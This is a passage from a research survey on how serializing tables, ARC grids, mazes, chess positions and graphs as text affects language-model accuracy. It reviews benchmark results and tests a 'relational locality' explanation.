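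Input length affected GPT-4o's score more than format did. Its average score fell from 78.6 on the shortest inputs to 54.9 on the longest, while the gap between its best format, Markdown, and its worst, JSON, was 8.7 points. The format gap varied widely among other strong models and was 12.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 1.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to format, but that conclusion depends on how one measures sensitivity. They divide the gap between a model's best and worst format by its average score. By that measure, the gap is 36% for Phi-4 Mini, a small model, and 14% for GPT-4o. In points, GPT-4o's gap is larger, at 8.7 compared with 6.3 for Phi-4 Mini. Phi-4 Mini looks more sensitive by their measure mainly because its average score is only about 17.

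JSON was the worst format for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but we can't determine from this result alone whether syntax, length or order was responsible. The result seems to count against relational locality, because JSON usually puts a column name beside every value. However, JSON also makes tables longer, and pandas, the software library used for these conversions, can write it by rows or by columns.

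The benchmark can't show the reversal between tall and wide tables either. Li and colleagues made single tables longer by adding rows, so the longest tables are tall, and length grows with the number of rows. They also kept only questions of medium difficulty for three strong models, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions.

Ma and colleagues give the usual advice to use query languages or data-analysis software when a lookup has to be exact. However, in a comparison on 100 questions by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7 when it read the tables directly and 30.2 when it had to write queries. Many of the benchmark's questions require more than exact lookup, and queries handle some of its tables badly because they mix number formats or need outside knowledge.

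### Frontier models in 2026

Recent tests on stronger models find only small differences between most formats. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three large open models questions about the same tables in six formats, including a new extension of Markdown. The models averaged between 80.8% and 81.3% on five of the formats. They averaged 77.7% on LaTeX, largely because the scoring program couldn't read some of the answers. They did about as well with CSV as with HTML, with less than half the tokens, even though CSV can't mark merged cells.

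Two features of the test limit what can be concluded from this near-tie. The tables were small, averaging about 3 to 12 columns depending on their complexity. Kim and colleagues also kept only questions that two small models had already answered correctly, which limits how much format could affect the results.

Two other benchmarks had similar results. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), HTML worked better than Markdown for 7 of 11 AI agents, but the differences were generally modest. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of tables from telecommunications standards, HTML was best for most models, but Markdown did nearly as well with 42% fewer tokens. McMillan also found small average differences for database descriptions.

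HTML, Markdown, CSV and LaTeX all normally list a table row by row, so these tests mostly compare punctuation and labels. They are good evidence that the choice of markup rarely affects a strong model much. They provide little evidence about how the same model would handle a wide table listed by rows and then by columns. Some evidence suggests that frontier models can handle wide tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), one copied a designated column from among as many as 60 with almost no errors.

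Labels can still help in one task and hurt in another. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that JSON, which repeats column names, did better than Markdown and LaTeX on lookup but worse on ordered calculations across several rows. Relational locality would roughly predict this, because the extra names put each value next to its label but push the rows further apart.

Frontier models do much worse when a table's layout is wrong. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) damaged Wikipedia tables in ways a person could repair, such as shifting a column down so its values no longer lined up with the right rows. The questions and correct answers stayed the same.

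| Model and set-up | Intact tables | Damaged layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, text only | 81.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4, text and code | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text only | 88.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text and code | 87.6% | 74.0% |

The task is harder than ordinary lookup because the model must detect and repair the damage before answering. Other kinds of damage, such as stray characters and wrong units, also lowered accuracy. For Claude Opus 4.6 without code, they lowered it about as much as a damaged layout did, so not all of the loss is due to position.

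Code tools recovered only a few points on the damaged layouts. A program that matches values by row number will make the same mistake as a reader who trusts the layout. Warning the models that tables might be damaged recovered only 2 to 3 points on its own, but combining the warning with code recovered about 12 points for GPT-5.4 and 7 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even with both, the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 with the table as text, answered only 57.4% of the questions on tables with shifted columns correctly.

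## Grids, mazes and board positions

In pictures, mazes and chess positions, it matters which squares are above and below each other, unlike in the stockroom table. When the text lists such a grid row by row, relational locality predicts that models will make more mistakes with vertical relations than with horizontal ones.

The ARC-AGI puzzles began as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and a single unstated rule, such as "move the shape down one square" or "colour each shape according to its size", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry.

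### Turning a puzzle on its side

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, gave GPT-4 text versions of 50 easy ARC puzzles. They counted a puzzle as easy if ARGA, a search program with only 15 operations, had already solved it. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 50 and gave a correct explanation for only 3 of those.

GPT-4 solved more puzzles when the text had a vertical bar between the digits. It solved 5 or 9, depending on the prompt, when the text used one digit per square with nothing in between, and 11 or 12 with the bars. Merged tokens could explain this, but Xu and colleagues did not examine the tokens.

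They then chose three kinds of task with clearly horizontal or vertical objects and made versions in both orientations. In a grid 10 squares wide, a horizontal bar might take up places 34, 35 and 36 in the text, while a vertical bar of the same length might take up places 34, 44 and 54. The table shows how many of 50 tasks GPT-4 solved when the text listed every square and when it listed whole objects.

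| Task | Squares, horizontal | Squares, vertical | Objects, horizontal | Objects, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

The drop from 46 to 1 is among the largest effects of layout in any study. The rule and the colours are the same in both orientations, so the drop can't be due to a harder rule. The test closely resembles the comparison of row-major and column-major tables, because turning a grid 90 degrees clockwise and writing it row by row gives the same sequence of squares as writing the original column by column, from bottom to top.

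However, GPT-4 had to write the answer grid as well as read the question, so it may have understood some vertical tasks and then failed to write the answer. The other models in the study, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, solved at most 2 of 50 tasks in either orientation, which is too few to show an effect.

### Listing objects instead of squares

Xu and colleagues made the object lists with ARGA, which grouped the coloured squares into objects and described each object by its attributes. With these lists, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 easy puzzles instead of 13, and most of the gap between horizontal and vertical tasks disappeared.

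Part of the improvement from 13 to 23 probably has nothing to do with layout. ARGA can group squares in several ways, and for each puzzle Xu and colleagues used the grouping that ARGA selected as best for finding the solution. The list therefore gave GPT-4 a hint about the answer. Across all 400 ARC training puzzles, the improvement was much smaller, from 81 solved (20%) to 97 (24%). The near-equal scores for the two orientations are better evidence about the effect of layout, because a hint about grouping should help with horizontal and vertical tasks alike.

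Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 18 kinds of puzzle that have a single row of squares instead of a grid. Given the puzzles as lists of squares, GPT-4 solved 374 of 900, or 42%, compared with 26% of the easy ARC puzzles. The single-row puzzles are simpler in other ways too, so the higher score may not be due to the layout.

Failures on single-row puzzles are more informative, because every object is already an unbroken stretch of text. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 puzzles that required moving an object one square, but only 13 that required two squares and 12 that required three. Vertical distance can't be the cause, and a likely explanation is that the model miscounted.

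Object lists raised these three scores to 50, 50 and 49, and the total to 757 of 900, or 84%. The score for mirroring an object rose only from 10 to 13, and the score for a task about odd and even numbers fell slightly. When the list also described how the objects were related, GPT-4 solved 16 of the 50 easy ARC puzzles instead of 23.

### A regression on pixel counts

Xu and colleagues also made an early attempt to predict GPT-4's success from a puzzle's structure. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to relate success to nine features, such as the number of coloured squares, the number of colours and the size of the grids. GPT-4 was more likely to fail when the new grid had more coloured squares, but more likely to succeed when the worked examples had more of them.

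They report how well the regression separated solved from unsolved puzzles as precision and recall. These figures match the following counts for the 50 easy puzzles:

| | GPT-4 solved it | GPT-4 did not |
|---|---|---|
| Regression said "solved" | 4 | 5 |
| Regression said "not solved" | 9 | 32 |

The regression predicted the outcome correctly for 36 puzzles. Always predicting "not solved" would have been correct for 37, so the nine features were of no practical use here. One of them, the number of squares that change in the new grid, also requires knowing the solution.

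The regression's features don't include whether objects run horizontally or vertically, the property that mattered most in the rotation test. That may be why the regression did much better when GPT-4 received object lists, which made orientation nearly irrelevant. With those lists, it correctly predicted GPT-4's results on 39 of 50 puzzles, compared with 27 for always predicting "not solved".

### Grids of growing size

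GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones solve much harder puzzles of this kind. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on simpler tasks with increasingly large grids. The models had to say which quarter of the grid contained an X, give its position after a reflection, find the letters nearest to and farthest from it, locate a hidden word, and slide the X until it hit a wall. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-4.1 and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a reasoning trace on the five smallest and five largest grid sizes.

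| Task | Largest grid | GPT-4.1, small | GPT-4.1, large | Claude, small | Claude, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the grid | 300 by 300 | 86% | 35% | 98% | 61% |
| Reflection | 200 by 200 | 14% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Nearest and farthest | 200 by 200 | 76% | 8% | 96% | 40% |
| Three-letter word | 100 by 100 | 72.5% | 0% | 95% | 2% |
| One slide | 75 by 75 | 64% | 16% | 92% | 2% |

Guessing among the four quarters at random would score 25%, so GPT-4.1 was close to chance on the largest grids. Claude scored only 58% on the largest grids in the same task, even with a reasoning trace of up to 16,000 tokens. That is too few tokens to copy out the 90,000 squares of a 300 by 300 grid.

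Grid size clearly predicts failure in these tests, but it combines several causes. A larger grid means a longer prompt, more rows and columns to count, and more distance between vertical neighbours. In the quarters task, most errors began with a wrong position for the X, and the models then usually named the quarter that matched that position. In the task about the nearest and farthest letters, around half of the errors were arithmetic mistakes.

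The word search separates the effect of direction from that of size. The models did best on words spelled left to right, next best on words spelled right to left, and worst on words spelled bottom to top. Right-to-left and bottom-to-top words both have their letters in reverse order in the text, so reversal can't explain the difference between them. But consecutive letters of a horizontal word are next to each other in the text, while those of a vertical word are 50 places apart in a grid 50 squares wide. Relational locality predicts this pattern, although Bai and colleagues ran each combination of settings only ten times.

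They also tried to fix the failures by changing the notation. Removing the spaces between the dots clearly improved the answers about quarters, probably because merged dots left fewer items to count. In the word search, removing the spaces made accuracy fall faster as the grid grew, because the tokenizer joined neighbouring letters into fragments that often did not match the hidden word. Removing spaces therefore doesn't work as a general rule for writing grids.

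Another version of the word search listed every letter with its row and column number. This should have helped if hidden positions were the main problem, but Bai and colleagues found no significant improvement. The labels give each letter's position, but the model still has to find the letter below it elsewhere in a list much longer than the original grid.

### Mazes drawn as pictures or written as connections

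A maze can reach a model as a drawing made of characters or as a list of the squares that connect. Here is a small maze in both forms, where S is the start, E is the exit, # is a wall and each pair of numbers gives a row and a column, counted from 0:

```
S . #      (0,0)-(0,1)
# . .      (0,1)-(1,1)
# # E      (1,1)-(1,2)
           (1,2)-(2,2)
```

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, used both forms for mazes from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9, with 50 mazes of each size. The model had to write out the shortest route as a list of coordinates. These are the results when the prompt told the models to reason step by step:

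| Model | Form | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 | 9 by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Connections | 86% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drawing | 34% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Connections | 78% | 60% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Drawing | 26% | 8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Connections | 74% | 40% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Drawing | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | Connections | 30% | 24% | 8% |
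| GPT-5-mini | Drawing | 32% | 16% | 12% |

On the smaller mazes, three of the four models did far better with a list of connections than with a drawing. However, the list gives the model information that it would have to work out from the drawing. To move down from the second square of the top row in the drawing, a model has to find the second square of the next row, check that it isn't a wall, and work out its coordinates. With the list, it only has to find another pair that contains the starting square, (0,1).

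The small maze has 12 pairs of neighbouring squares, and whoever wrote the list already checked them all and kept the 4 that are open. A 9 by 9 grid has 144 pairs to check. The gap between the two forms therefore reflects the benefit of this checking as well as the effect of layout. A fairer comparison would label each square of the drawing with its coordinates and let the model work out which squares connect.

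The prompt mattered as much as the form in which the maze was given. Gemini did better with connections than with drawings when told to reason step by step, but without that instruction it scored 8% on 5 by 5 mazes from connections and 34% from drawings. A list of connections is only useful if the model searches through it. According to Li and colleagues, the most common failure was heading straight for the exit and ignoring the walls.

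The scores may also be unreliable. The mazes contain loops, so some may have several good routes, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference route exactly. GPT-5-mini scored 30% on 5 by 5 mazes from connections, yet made no mistakes on 200 questions about which of two squares was closer by path in mazes of the same size. It may have found good routes that the scoring rejected.

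The scores for the drawings are also suspiciously uniform. On 7 by 7 drawings, Gemini scored 16% with each of three prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored between 14% and 16%. Something in the drawings or the scoring may have capped the scores regardless of what the model did. In the paper's sample drawing, walls block the exit on both sides, so no route reaches it. This may be an error only in the illustration, but it makes it harder to trust that both forms described the same mazes. The study is therefore weaker evidence for an effect of layout than the size of the gap suggests.

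Models also get lost in mazes when there is no map to read. In *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025), the model receives at each step its coordinates, the coordinates of the exit, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction and a record of every square it has visited. OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15 by 15 and one 30 by 30 maze, but failed at 40 by 40. None of the other seven models solved a maze larger than 12 by 12.

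Every failure ended with the model returning to one square until it reached the limit of ten visits. Claude Sonnet 4 solved mazes up to 12 by 12 with English instructions, but only up to 8 by 8 with Icelandic ones. So maze size can predict failure even when serialization plays no part, but the size at which a model fails also depends on the language of the instructions.

### Four ways to write a chess position

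Chess offers a cleaner comparison, because players and programs already use several exact notations. After White opens by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares forward, the position can be written as a move list, a compact string called FEN, a piece list or a drawn board:

```
Move list:   1. e4
FEN:         rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR
Piece list:  White King: e1, White Queen: d1, ...
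Drawn board: r n b q k b n r
             p p p p p p p p
             . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . .
             . . . . P . . .
             . . . . . . . .
             P P P P . P P P
             R N B Q K B N R
```

FEN writes the board row by row from the top, with a slash between rows and a digit for each run of empty squares. Capital letters stand for white pieces and small letters for black ones. The example leaves out whose turn it is and a few other details that a full FEN records. A move list preserves the order of the moves, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out, but a reader has to replay them to know the position.

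In FEN, the moved pawn is the P in "4P3". A reader has to count four slashes to find its row and add up the empty squares before it to find its column. In the drawn board, every square is 16 characters after the square above it. If Black advances a pawn the same way, two characters change in the drawn board. In FEN, "pppppppp" becomes "pppp1ppp" and "8" becomes "4p3".

In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave models a position and a move and asked for the resulting position in the same notation. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 47.4% with drawn boards and 3.9% with FEN, on a measure that gives credit for each correct row. The gap was smaller but still substantial for larger models. Part of the gap came from answers that did not follow the required format, which were more common with FEN.

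After training on the task, Qwen3-8B followed the format almost perfectly in both notations, but it got the whole board right 93.4% of the time with drawn boards and 61.3% with FEN. Kim and colleagues then trained it to read FEN, draw the board in its reasoning trace and answer in FEN. Accuracy rose to 91.2%, although the input and output notations were the same as before and the responses were only slightly longer. Even before this training, Qwen3-8B often drew the board for itself when given a FEN.

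Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain why models struggle with FEN. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) note in *ChessQA* that FEN is so common in online databases and forums that models have almost certainly seen it in training. The chess results therefore support the second premise, about implicit relations, at least for small models.

The notation made almost no difference to how often the models chose the best move. After training on that task, Qwen3-8B chose it 18.1% of the time in both notations, and Qwen3-14B chose it 19.9% of the time with FEN and 20.6% with drawn boards. Choosing a move requires judgement about the game, which seems to have limited the scores more than reading the position did.

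Results from whole games are even harder to trace to notation. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play an opponent that moved at random, and let them request a drawn board and a list of legal moves. On average, models without special training in reasoning won only 0.7% of their games and lost 71.9% because they failed to give a valid command or move. Those failures may have nothing to do with reading the board.

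### Finding the pieces and the legal moves

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how well models read positions. They gave models a FEN and the name of a square, and asked which piece stood there and where it could legally move. Some of the 200 questions were traps, such as an empty square or a piece belonging to the side whose turn it wasn't.

| Model | Piece named correctly | Share of legal moves found | Share of listed moves that were legal |
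|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.5% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0% | 18.8% | 14.1% |

Strong models could thus read FEN almost perfectly by 2025, even though it uses digits for runs of empty squares and so doesn't show the columns directly. Qwen3-8B, which did so badly at updating a FEN, usually could not say what was on a given square. GPT-5 did similarly well to the strong models in tests by Wen and colleagues, correctly answering 97% of 1,100 questions about pieces, legal moves and updated positions when it reasoned before answering. These results count against the fourth premise, that the loss persists in newer models, at least for a board of 64 squares.

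GPT-5 still misread the board on harder tasks. Among its wrong answers across the whole benchmark, Wen and colleagues found cases where it put a knight on the wrong square or included a piece that wasn't there, and then proposed an illegal move.

To see how much such errors matter, they added a complete piece list to the prompts of two weaker models. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing only the examples of how to format an answer had almost no effect. The added text contains the answer to one of the benchmark's 50 tasks, which is to write out the piece list. That task makes up only 100 of the 3,500 questions, so it can account for at most 3 points of the improvement.

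### Replaying a list of moves

A move list hides the position differently. It may put a piece next to the square it moved to, but a later move can make that information out of date. Liu and colleagues gave models the same 1,000 positions as FEN and as the history of the game, and measured how often they proposed a legal move. The first four models in the table reason at length before answering, and the last three don't.

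| Model | Legal moves from FEN | Legal moves from the game history |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 75.3% |

All four reasoning models did worse with the move history, while the others did as well or better. Liu and colleagues concluded from the responses that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to rebuild the board and lost track of it, particularly in long games. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly continued from the last move without rebuilding the board. A plausible reply to the last move is often legal but not necessarily good. GPT-4.1 chose one of the three best moves 29.3% of the time from FEN and 20.2% from the history.

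The number of moves so far is a structural feature that anyone can count in advance. Games in which the reasoning models proposed legal moves were significantly shorter than those in which they proposed illegal ones. For the other models, length made little difference. A predictor based on the length of a move list would therefore also need information about how the model approaches the task.

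## Graphs and networks

Unlike a chessboard, a graph has no fixed layout, so a model's answer shouldn't depend on how someone numbers the nodes or orders the edges. If it does, the model is responding to something in the text that isn't part of the graph.

### What invariance requires

The four-node graph from the first section has edges between nodes 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Suppose someone swaps the numbers of nodes 3 and 4. The answer to "How many neighbours does the best-connected node have?" is still three, but the answer to "Which node is best connected?" changes from 3 to 4 because that node has a new number.

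We can write both requirements with the adjacency matrix, A. If P is a matrix that rearranges the node numbers, PAPᵀ describes the same graph after renumbering. A function f that gives one answer about the whole graph is invariant if, for every P,

f(PAPᵀ) = f(A)

A function that gives one answer per node should rearrange its answers in the same way, which is known as equivariance:

f(PAPᵀ) = P f(A)

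Graph neural networks, which are designed for this kind of data, satisfy these equations whatever they have learned. Herbst and colleagues point out that language models have no such guarantee, because two edge lists for the same graph are two different prompts.

A model can be invariant without being accurate, for example by answering "7" to every question. But a model that always answers questions about the whole graph correctly must be invariant, so a model can become more consistent just by making fewer mistakes.

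### One read or a full scan

Herbst and colleagues separate node labelling, data structure with ordering, and syntax, which is useful because each should affect a model differently. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change how much work it takes to find an answer, but changing the data structure or its order can. Changing the syntax may make the text less familiar to the model.

Here is the four-node graph with each edge in both directions, first sorted and then shuffled:

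```
sorted     (1,2) (1,3) (2,1) (2,3) (3,1) (3,2) (3,4) (4,3)
shuffled   (3,4) (2,1) (1,3) (4,3) (3,2) (1,2) (2,3) (3,1)
```

In the sorted list, the three pairs that start with 3 are next to each other, so a reader looking for the neighbours of node 3 can go to the first of them and stop when a pair starts with 4. In the shuffled list, the same pairs are in first, fifth and eighth place, and a reader who stops before the end will miss at least one.

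The difference grows with the size of the graph. The 19-node example from the first section has 33 edges, or 66 pairs when each edge is listed in both directions. One pass through the sorted list gives the neighbours of every node. With the shuffled list, looking up each node separately takes 19 passes, or 1,254 pairs. Attention can process many pairs at once, so these counts don't directly predict errors, but they show which orders make the task harder.

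Listing each edge only once halves the length but separates some neighbours of the same node, even in a sorted list. In (1,2) (1,3) (2,3) (3,4), node 2's two edges come first and third. An adjacency list keeps each node's neighbours together, even if someone shuffles the nodes and the neighbours within each entry.

### Early evidence on order

In an early study, *Talk like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) found that listing a node's neighbours together in the prompt had a large effect on accuracy. When asked for all the neighbours of a node, Google's PaLM 62B was right 19.8% of the time if the prompt listed edges as pairs and 53.8% if it listed each node with its neighbours. The gap narrowed when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, with accuracies of 22.4% and 30.2%.

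When the question was whether two nodes share an edge, pairs did slightly better, with 45.8% against 39.6%. Relational locality predicts this too, because a pair puts both ends of the edge together. However, always answering "no" would have scored 54%, so this result is weak evidence.

The two formats also differ in length and wording. *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these differences by changing only the order of an edge list. A breadth-first order starts at one node and works outwards level by level. A depth-first order follows a chain of edges as far as possible before going back. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy, averaged over five prompt styles.

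| Task | Random | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether two nodes are connected | 78.4% | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| Say whether the graph has a loop | 64.5% | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| Find a shortest path | 30.1% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Find a path that visits every node once | 31.5% | 42.9% | 52.4% |
| Put tasks after their prerequisites | 46.9% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

Both orders tend to put edges that share a node close together, and both beat random order on every task. Two other orders, which started with the most important nodes, also beat random order. This is good evidence for relational locality in an old model.

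But locality doesn't explain which order is best. Depth-first order worked best for paths that visit every node, perhaps because such a list already traces long paths through the graph. The program that sorts the edges may then be solving part of the problem for the model, as the program that listed the open connections did for mazes.

Training on graphs doesn't necessarily remove the effect of order. *GraphSOS* (2025) gives an example in which GraphGPT, a language model trained on graph data, classified a node in a citation network correctly with one order and incorrectly with another.

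### A larger test of all three choices

Herbst and colleagues tested this systematically with Erdős, a benchmark of graph problems. They used 49 tasks with 100 graphs each and rewrote the graphs in many ways, for over 1.5 million model runs in total. They set the models to give the same output for the same input, so differences between runs came from the rewriting.

They compared three pairs of models: small Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, versions of these called G1 that other researchers had trained on Erdős problems, and OpenAI's larger open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. This training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the original graphs from 34% to 69%.

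It also made the model more dependent on how the graphs were written. These are results for G1-7B on the same graphs:

| Task | Edge list, sorted | Edge list, shuffled | Adjacency list, sorted | Adjacency list, shuffled | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 74.0% | 49.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 22.0% |
| Clustering around a node | 86.0% | 69.4% | 84.0% | 80.7% | 44.0% |
| Number of separate parts | 87.0% | 61.0% | 84.0% | 66.3% | 43.0% |

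On the first two tasks, shuffling hurt G1-7B's performance much more when it separated the neighbours, as relational locality predicts. Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain this difference. The training graphs were edge lists in breadth-first order, so a shuffled adjacency list, which keeps neighbours together, was also unfamiliar, but it reduced performance only a little. On the third task, performance dropped sharply even when the neighbours stayed together.

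Qwen-7B, the model before this training, lost little accuracy on these tasks when the edges were shuffled, mainly because its accuracy was already low. It found 30.0% of shortest paths with sorted edges and 31.3% with shuffled ones. G1-7B was still better than Qwen-7B after shuffling, so a model can be the better choice even if shuffling lowers its accuracy more.

Some of G1's errors were unrelated to finding neighbours. When each edge appeared in both directions, G1-7B's accuracy at counting edges fell from 96% to 17%, although the prompt explained the duplication. In training, the number of node pairs listed had equalled the number of edges, and the model probably kept counting pairs. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120B fell only from 90% to 84%.

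### A shortcut that renumbering exposed

In bipartite matching, the nodes form two groups, such as workers and jobs, and the task is to make as many pairs as possible from the allowed combinations. In Erdős, the first group always has the lowest numbers. With four workers and five jobs, the workers would be 1 to 4 and the jobs 5 to 9. A model can learn this regularity instead of working out the groups from the edges.

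Herbst and colleagues randomly renumbered every test graph ten times, which mixed up the two groups' numbers. G1's accuracy on the task dropped. They conclude that G1 had learned in training to rely on the numbering, which a test with the original numbers would not have revealed.

Shuffling the order of the edges and of the two ends of each edge, without changing the numbers, also caused a large drop on this task. G1-7B fell from 85% to 8%, Qwen-7B from 14% to 1% and gpt-oss-120B from 94% to 70%. In a sorted list, the lower number comes first in each pair, so all the first numbers belong to one group. Shuffling the ends hides this clue, which may be why even the untrained models did worse.

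Across tasks with numerical answers, G1's answers varied less between renumberings than Qwen's. Herbst and colleagues attribute this mostly to better accuracy rather than to invariance. On the hardest tasks, however, G1's answers were more consistent than Qwen's but not much more accurate.

### Size, syntax and a misleading label

The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, was much less sensitive to edge order. It found shortest paths 98.0% of the time with sorted edge lists and 97.7% with fully shuffled ones. Apart from bipartite matching, a clear exception was maximum flow, which asks how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. Shuffling the edge list reduced the model's accuracy on this task from 81% to 45%. Accuracy was also low with shuffled adjacency lists, at 58%, so separated neighbours can't be the only cause.

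Syntax made little difference to gpt-oss-120B. It averaged about 88% with each of plain text, JSON and code for NetworkX, a graph library, and did worse only with code for PyG, a library for graph neural networks. The smaller G1-3B was far more affected, listing a node's neighbours correctly 94% of the time with plain text but only 40% with PyG.

PyG differs from the others in more than syntax. It writes the first ends of all the edges and then all the second ends:

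```
[[1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 3, 4],
 [2, 1, 3, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3]]
```

The two ends of an edge are 8 places apart here and 66 apart in the graph with 33 edges. A reader has to count to match them, as with a column-major table that lists all its headers first. Herbst and colleagues suggest that this explains the low scores. If they are right, the worst "syntax" result is an effect of order.

The gpt-oss models differ from the others in size and training, and they reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made them more robust. For most of the tasks tested, it does count against the fourth premise, that the loss persists in newer models.

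### Moving only the nodes

Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, measured how node order affected a model trained on randomly ordered graphs. Each node contained filler text, an access code, the name of the next node to visit and the name of a decoy. The question gave a starting node and asked for the code at the node reached after following a certain number of references, or hops. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, further trained on this task.

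Vajda then moved around the nodes on the correct path as a block, without changing their text or the question. The table gives the average accuracy on 200 graphs with 128 nodes, 128 tokens of filler per node and two hops.

| Position of the block | Path in order | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| One quarter in | 88.8% | 52.8% |
| Middle | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| Three quarters in | 70.7% | 37.3% |
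| End, next to the question | 63.5% | 40.8% |

The best and worst orders are 56.7 points apart. The comparison is paired, with the same facts and almost identical text in each order, so neither length nor difficulty can explain the gap.

The result doesn't fit a simple version of relational locality. With the nodes in random order, which usually scatters the path, accuracy was 74.2%, higher than in six of the ten arrangements that kept the path together. Direction and position mattered more than closeness here, although blocks of this kind may also have been unfamiliar because the model was trained on random orders.

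### A model that cannot use the node order

Vajda also trained a version of the same Llama model that receives the graph's links separately from the text. It differs from the ordinary model in three ways.

Its position count restarts at zero in every node, so a token's position shows where it is within its node but not where the node is in the prompt. Tokens in the graph can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so no node has the advantage of coming last. Finally, the model adds a number to each attention score that depends on how the two nodes are connected. For token i in node u and token j in node v, the score is

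qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(u, v)

The first part is the ordinary attention score. The second part, b(u, v), is zero within a node. Between nodes, the model learns to calculate it from the length of the shortest path, the chance that a random walk leads from one node to the other, and a measure that accounts for edge direction.

Listing the nodes in a different order changes none of these quantities, so it can't change the answer either, apart from rounding errors. In Vajda's test, the answer stayed the same in 11,997 of 12,000 comparisons. With 128 nodes and two hops, accuracy was 100% in every order.

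The connections alone don't identify the answer, because the decoys are also links. On graphs with 32 nodes and three hops, a rule that used only distances would score 15.6%, while the graph-aware model scored 99%. The model therefore had to use the text to choose between the correct link and the decoy.

Order sensitivity in language models is therefore avoidable. But to use the method, someone must supply the graph as nodes and links, which is easy when the network is stored in a database and harder when a report only describes it in words.

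### More hops are a separate problem

The number of hops affected the ordinary Llama model even more than the order did. With 16 nodes in random order and 64 tokens per node, accuracy fell from 95.5% at two hops to 27.5% at four. With 128 nodes it fell from 88.0% to 8.5%. When Vajda moved the path around in graphs of 32 and 128 nodes, accuracy at four hops never exceeded 25% in any order. A prediction based only on order would have been too high for some of these arrangements.

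Theory helps explain why hops are hard when a model answers without writing out its reasoning. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) proved that one layer is enough for simple retrieval. Deciding whether two nodes are connected requires a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size.

The logarithm appears because information can spread faster than one hop per layer. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer in which each layer triples the range of each node's information. Suppose every node already has information about the nodes up to d hops away. Two nodes up to 2d hops apart then both have information about some common node, so attention can link them. One can copy the other's information,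 which reaches another d hops, for a total of 3d.

Starting from direct neighbours, L layers can reach nodes up to 3ᴸ hops away, or 9 hops for two layers and 27 for three. Ye and colleagues proved that a network can't exceed this limit if none of its weights are negative. Trained networks matched the theory and reached 99% accuracy only on pairs of nodes within that range.

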